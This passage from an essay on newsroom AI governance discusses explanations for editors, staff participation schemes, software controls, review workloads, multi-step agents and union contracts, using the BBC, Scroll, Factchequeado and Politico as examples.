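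The workshops therefore helped participants understand AI and began to give them a say in it. *Public Service Media & AI*, the Centre for Data, Culture & Society's report on discussions between academics and the industry, calls for citizens and practitioners to help design and develop AI. To involve them in this way, the BBC would have to hold such a workshop while a real decision was still open, and the decision-maker would have to reply to the participants.

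### Explanations that suit an expert's work

Journalists who help design a tool can also say what it should explain to them. In *Explainability for experts* (2021), Simkute, Luger and colleagues propose a framework for such explanations, which came out of the BBC project that Luger and Jones summarise. Simkute and colleagues argue that explanations should fit the way people make decisions, which depends on their expertise, the risk involved and the time available. For example, an experienced editor often recognises a familiar problem at a glance, while a beginner may have to work through the possibilities.

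The framework suggests several changes that the BBC could make to Style Assist, the tool that redrafts local reporters' stories for a senior journalist to check:

- **Expertise:** The senior journalist knows BBC style, so she does not need the software to explain why it shortened a sentence. She was not at the council meeting, however, so it should highlight every change to a number, a quotation, an attribution or a word such as "may".
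- **Risk:** A story about a village fair needs little more than that. If a story accuses a councillor of misusing money, the software could show both versions side by side and ask her to contact the reporter.
- **Time:** A few minutes before a deadline, she can use a list of changed facts. An account of the model's general habits belongs in her training.

A new sub-editor might also need to know why the software highlighted a change. However, explanations can make people trust a system more even when it is wrong. Asking people to think about a problem before they see the AI's recommendation may partly remedy this. It reduced their reliance on AI in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, which *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) cites. The BBC could ask the senior journalist to mark the riskiest claim in the original story before she sees the redraft.

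This would use up some of the time Style Assist saves. She would understand more and be better able to use her power to reject a redraft, but she would still have no say in how the BBC trains the model.

### Gradual Voluntary Participation

Sorrentino and colleagues based their proposal on interviews with ten people at an independent local newsroom in continental Europe. The ten were the director, a social media manager and eight journalists, one of whom also had a technical role. Each interview lasted about an hour.

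The staff cared more about rules and responsibility than about the technical design of AI. One journalist wanted to know "what I must not do with AI specifically as a journalist" rather than take a technical course. Others wanted to help decide which uses to allow and what should happen when something went wrong.

Eight of the ten would take part only under certain conditions. One said that giving feedback to technology companies was extra work and should count as paid time. Another wanted to join discussions but not to become a coordinator, because he was a journalist and saw everything else as an add-on to his job. Sorrentino and colleagues use the term "perception gap" for the difference between having a formal chance to participate and feeling that participating is worthwhile.

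They propose a grid on which staff can choose how to participate. One axis shows depth, from helping to define policies to building and maintaining shared systems. The other shows scope, from a single newsroom to the public. Staff don't have to progress to a higher level, so a journalist might spend weeks improving a prompt for her own desk and never attend an industry meeting, while a colleague might do the opposite.

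The paper sketches how this might develop:

1. A few journalists volunteer to try a summarising tool. The newsroom recognises their work, but nobody has to join them.
2. Staff meet to discuss problems with accuracy, tone or sourcing, and change the workflow. Short guides and workshops let people learn at their own pace.
3. Journalists keep the final say over what they publish, and the newsroom records when they edit or reject the AI's output.
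4. Several newsrooms agree on common standards and share prompts.
5. Newsrooms, unions and professional bodies negotiate with AI companies over data and licences.
6. Readers comment on AI-assisted articles and can look up how the newsroom made them.

The first two steps give staff understanding and a voice, and the third lets them veto individual outputs. Journalists don't gain much influence over the companies that make the models until the fifth step.

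The interviews are good evidence of why busy journalists might avoid another committee, but they do not test the proposal. The scenario is hypothetical, and Sorrentino and colleagues present the expected gains in trust as hypotheses. A public broadcaster with thousands of staff would also need a way to choose representatives, unlike a newsroom small enough for everyone to meet together.

Voluntary participation is also hard to define, because a newsroom can excuse a journalist from the meetings about a tool and still require her to use it. The paper recommends starting with voluntary trials and expanding them as trust grows, but leaves open what happens to staff who still want to refuse after that. It also acknowledges that managers may be in a hurry and that an invitation staff cannot decline is not really voluntary.

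### Participation that leaves decisions where they were

The same three researchers give reasons to be wary of proposals like their own. In their review *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino and colleagues warn of "pseudo-participation", in which an organisation consults people to legitimise a decision it has already made. Suppose a broadcaster signs a three-year contract for a drafting tool and then asks reporters where the tool's button should go. It may take their answers seriously and move the button, but the reporters had no part in the decision they cared about, which was whether to adopt the tool.

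The review uses Delgado and colleagues' four levels of participation: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the system. A journalist who may only approve or edit a model's output has very little power on this scale, however often she does it. Even a newsroom that collaborates closely with its staff reaches what the review calls a "participatory ceiling", because it cannot change the commercial model its tools are built on.

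Participation can also add to journalists' workload if they attend meetings and write feedback in their own time, while the same managers still make the same decisions. The review concludes that participation is more likely to shift authority if it comes early, if staff act together, and if the organisation formally supports it.

The BBC workshops were collective and had the organisation's support, but they dealt with possible futures and were not tied to a purchase or launch. Gradual Voluntary Participation could meet all the review's conditions, but Sorrentino and colleagues accept that it contains no penalties for managers who ignore the agreed process. They describe it as support for governance, which is fair because management can abandon it at will.

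Managers can reasonably reply that journalists should not have a veto over everything. A newsroom might reject automatic subtitles because they contain mistakes, even though deaf viewers would much rather have imperfect subtitles than none. Staff also have an interest in keeping their jobs, which will sometimes differ from the public's. A veto limited to uses that threaten accuracy, sources or fairness would be easier to justify than one covering any tool that staff dislike.

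### Controls built into the software

A broadcaster can also build an agreed rule into its software, so that following it does not depend on an editor's memory. Written policies often rely heavily on editors. CNTI reviews three papers covering 97 newsroom policies on AI and finds that few include clear oversight mechanisms. Some call for "appropriate" use without defining the term, and the policies deal poorly with subtle biases in tools from outside suppliers.

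The Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries in 2026 for its article on AI governance. In some newsrooms, journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without any formal policy. Others have principles, committees and a rule that people must check the output. Larger organisations have appointed specialists. Czech Television, a public broadcaster, appointed its first Responsible AI and Strategy Officer, Veronika Macurova Krizova, in January.

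Some interviewees now want systems that don't rely on people to catch every error. At Scroll, the Indian news site, Sannuta Raghu has introduced the "News Atom", which attaches information about source and context to the parts of each sentence. For instance, a label on "The mayor said the bridge was safe" could record that the claim came from the mayor. If a summary then stated that the bridge was safe, software could flag the missing attribution before an editor saw the summary.

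Newsrooms can also oversee AI through contracts and routine tests. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, has a chatbot that answers migrants' questions from selected official sources and its own journalism. Factchequeado negotiated regular automated tests with the supplier, and its staff also evaluate the chatbot every two weeks.

Software controls can increase or reduce journalists' power over how AI is used. If a system cannot publish a summary until the reporter of the original story has approved it, the reporter has a veto. If it accepts only one approved prompt, as in the BBC's trial of At a Glance, managers have limited what journalists can do. That limit may be sensible, but restrictions built into software are harder to challenge than those in a written policy, so journalists should be able to read the rule, see who set it and ask for a change.

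A control can also record an action without ensuring that anyone thought about it. Macurova Krizova told the Reuters Institute that it was very easy not to open the snippets an AI tool cites as its sources. Software could require journalists to open the snippets before continuing, but it could not ensure that they read them.

### When there is more output than time to check it

Suppose five editors each have two hours a day to check AI summaries. Together they have 600 minutes, enough to spend five minutes on each of 120 summaries. If the newsroom increases its output to 600 summaries a day without adding editors, they have one minute for each. They will probably still approve nearly all of them, but their approval will be much weaker evidence that a summary is accurate.

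Editors could carefully check a random sample of 120 of the day's 600 summaries. If 2 per cent of the summaries contained a serious error, the sample would include, on average, only two or three of the 12 bad ones, and the newsroom would publish the other nine or ten. Editors can therefore use sampling to judge how well a tool works, but it does not replace reading each item before publication.

A sample can also reveal patterns. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that people would increasingly need to look for these. After a month, the editors might find that the tool drops qualifications from health stories far more often than from sports reports. They could then check every health summary and only some of the sports ones.

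It could also produce fewer summaries. Scroll limits the amount of AI-assisted output that staff must review, which leaves them enough time for each check. Many news organisations have an incentive to produce more. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI. A manager who counts the minutes saved will see careful review as lost time unless she also counts the errors it catches.

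Limits on volume give staff a veto over the pace of their work, which training cannot give them. An editor with 600 summaries to check in ten hours has to let some faults through, however well she understands the tool. If she can refuse to take more than 120, her employer has to decide whether to hire more editors or publish less.

### Agents that carry out several steps

Human review becomes harder still if AI agents do several jobs in a row without supervision. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes publishers in North America and Europe whose AI systems gather information, draft articles, check facts and organise the newsroom's work.

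An editor who reads only the finished article sees very little of this process. If an agent searched for sources on a hospital closure and missed the patients' group, the article may still contain no false statements. An AI fact-checker might confirm every claim and also miss the omission, especially if it searched the same pages.

Small error rates also compound over several steps. If an agent gets each of four steps right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). A later step may correct an earlier mistake, or build on it and make it harder to find.

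The editor's veto over publication is necessary but comes late. Sorrentino and colleagues cite research by Berge and colleagues on AI in professional work, which found that preserving autonomy requires human judgement throughout the process, not just a chance to override the result. In a newsroom, an AI agent could stop after choosing its sources and wait for a journalist to add or remove some. It should stop again before contacting anyone outside the organisation, because a message could reveal a confidential investigation and nobody could undo that.

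Each stop uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A broadcaster could reasonably let an agent compile weather reports with few stops and require several for an investigation. The broadcaster also needs a log of the sources the agent opened and rejected, and a way for the journalist on duty to halt the agent without first finding a manager.

### What union bargaining adds

Most of the remedies so far depend on the employer's goodwill, but a union can negotiate binding terms and take disputes to someone outside the company. The journalists' union contract at Politico, a commercial American news site, required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering and 60 days' notice of AI that would significantly affect members' jobs. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with its AI-generated live summaries of political events and its AI report generator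 for subscribers.

This gave the journalists more than a workshop could, because management had to answer to an independent decision-maker. Still, the right to notice and negotiation gives staff a strong voice but only a limited veto. After 60 days of bargaining in good faith, an employer may be free to introduce a tool that its staff still oppose. The oversight clause is closer to a veto because it bans publishing AI-written news that nobody has checked, however long the company has negotiated.

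Public broadcasters could adopt similar terms. In Germany, staff councils, the elected bodies that represent public employees, generally have a legal say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor people's conduct or performance. That right could cover logs of how journalists use AI, or a rating system like Swedish Radio's. It would be less useful to a journalist who objected that a summarising tool was unfair to one side of a political dispute.

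A union agreement binds the broadcaster but not its suppliers. If a technology company changes its model without warning, the broadcaster cannot give staff 60 days' notice of the change. The union could ask for a clause requiring the broadcaster to suspend the tool until the newsroom has tested the new version. That would give the broadcaster a reason to seek advance notice in its contract with the supplier.

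Bargaining also leaves out people the agreement does not cover. Most of the contributors who lost their programmes at OFF Radio Kraków were not employees. A right to notice for permanent staff would have done little for them unless the union had also negotiated on behalf of freelancers.
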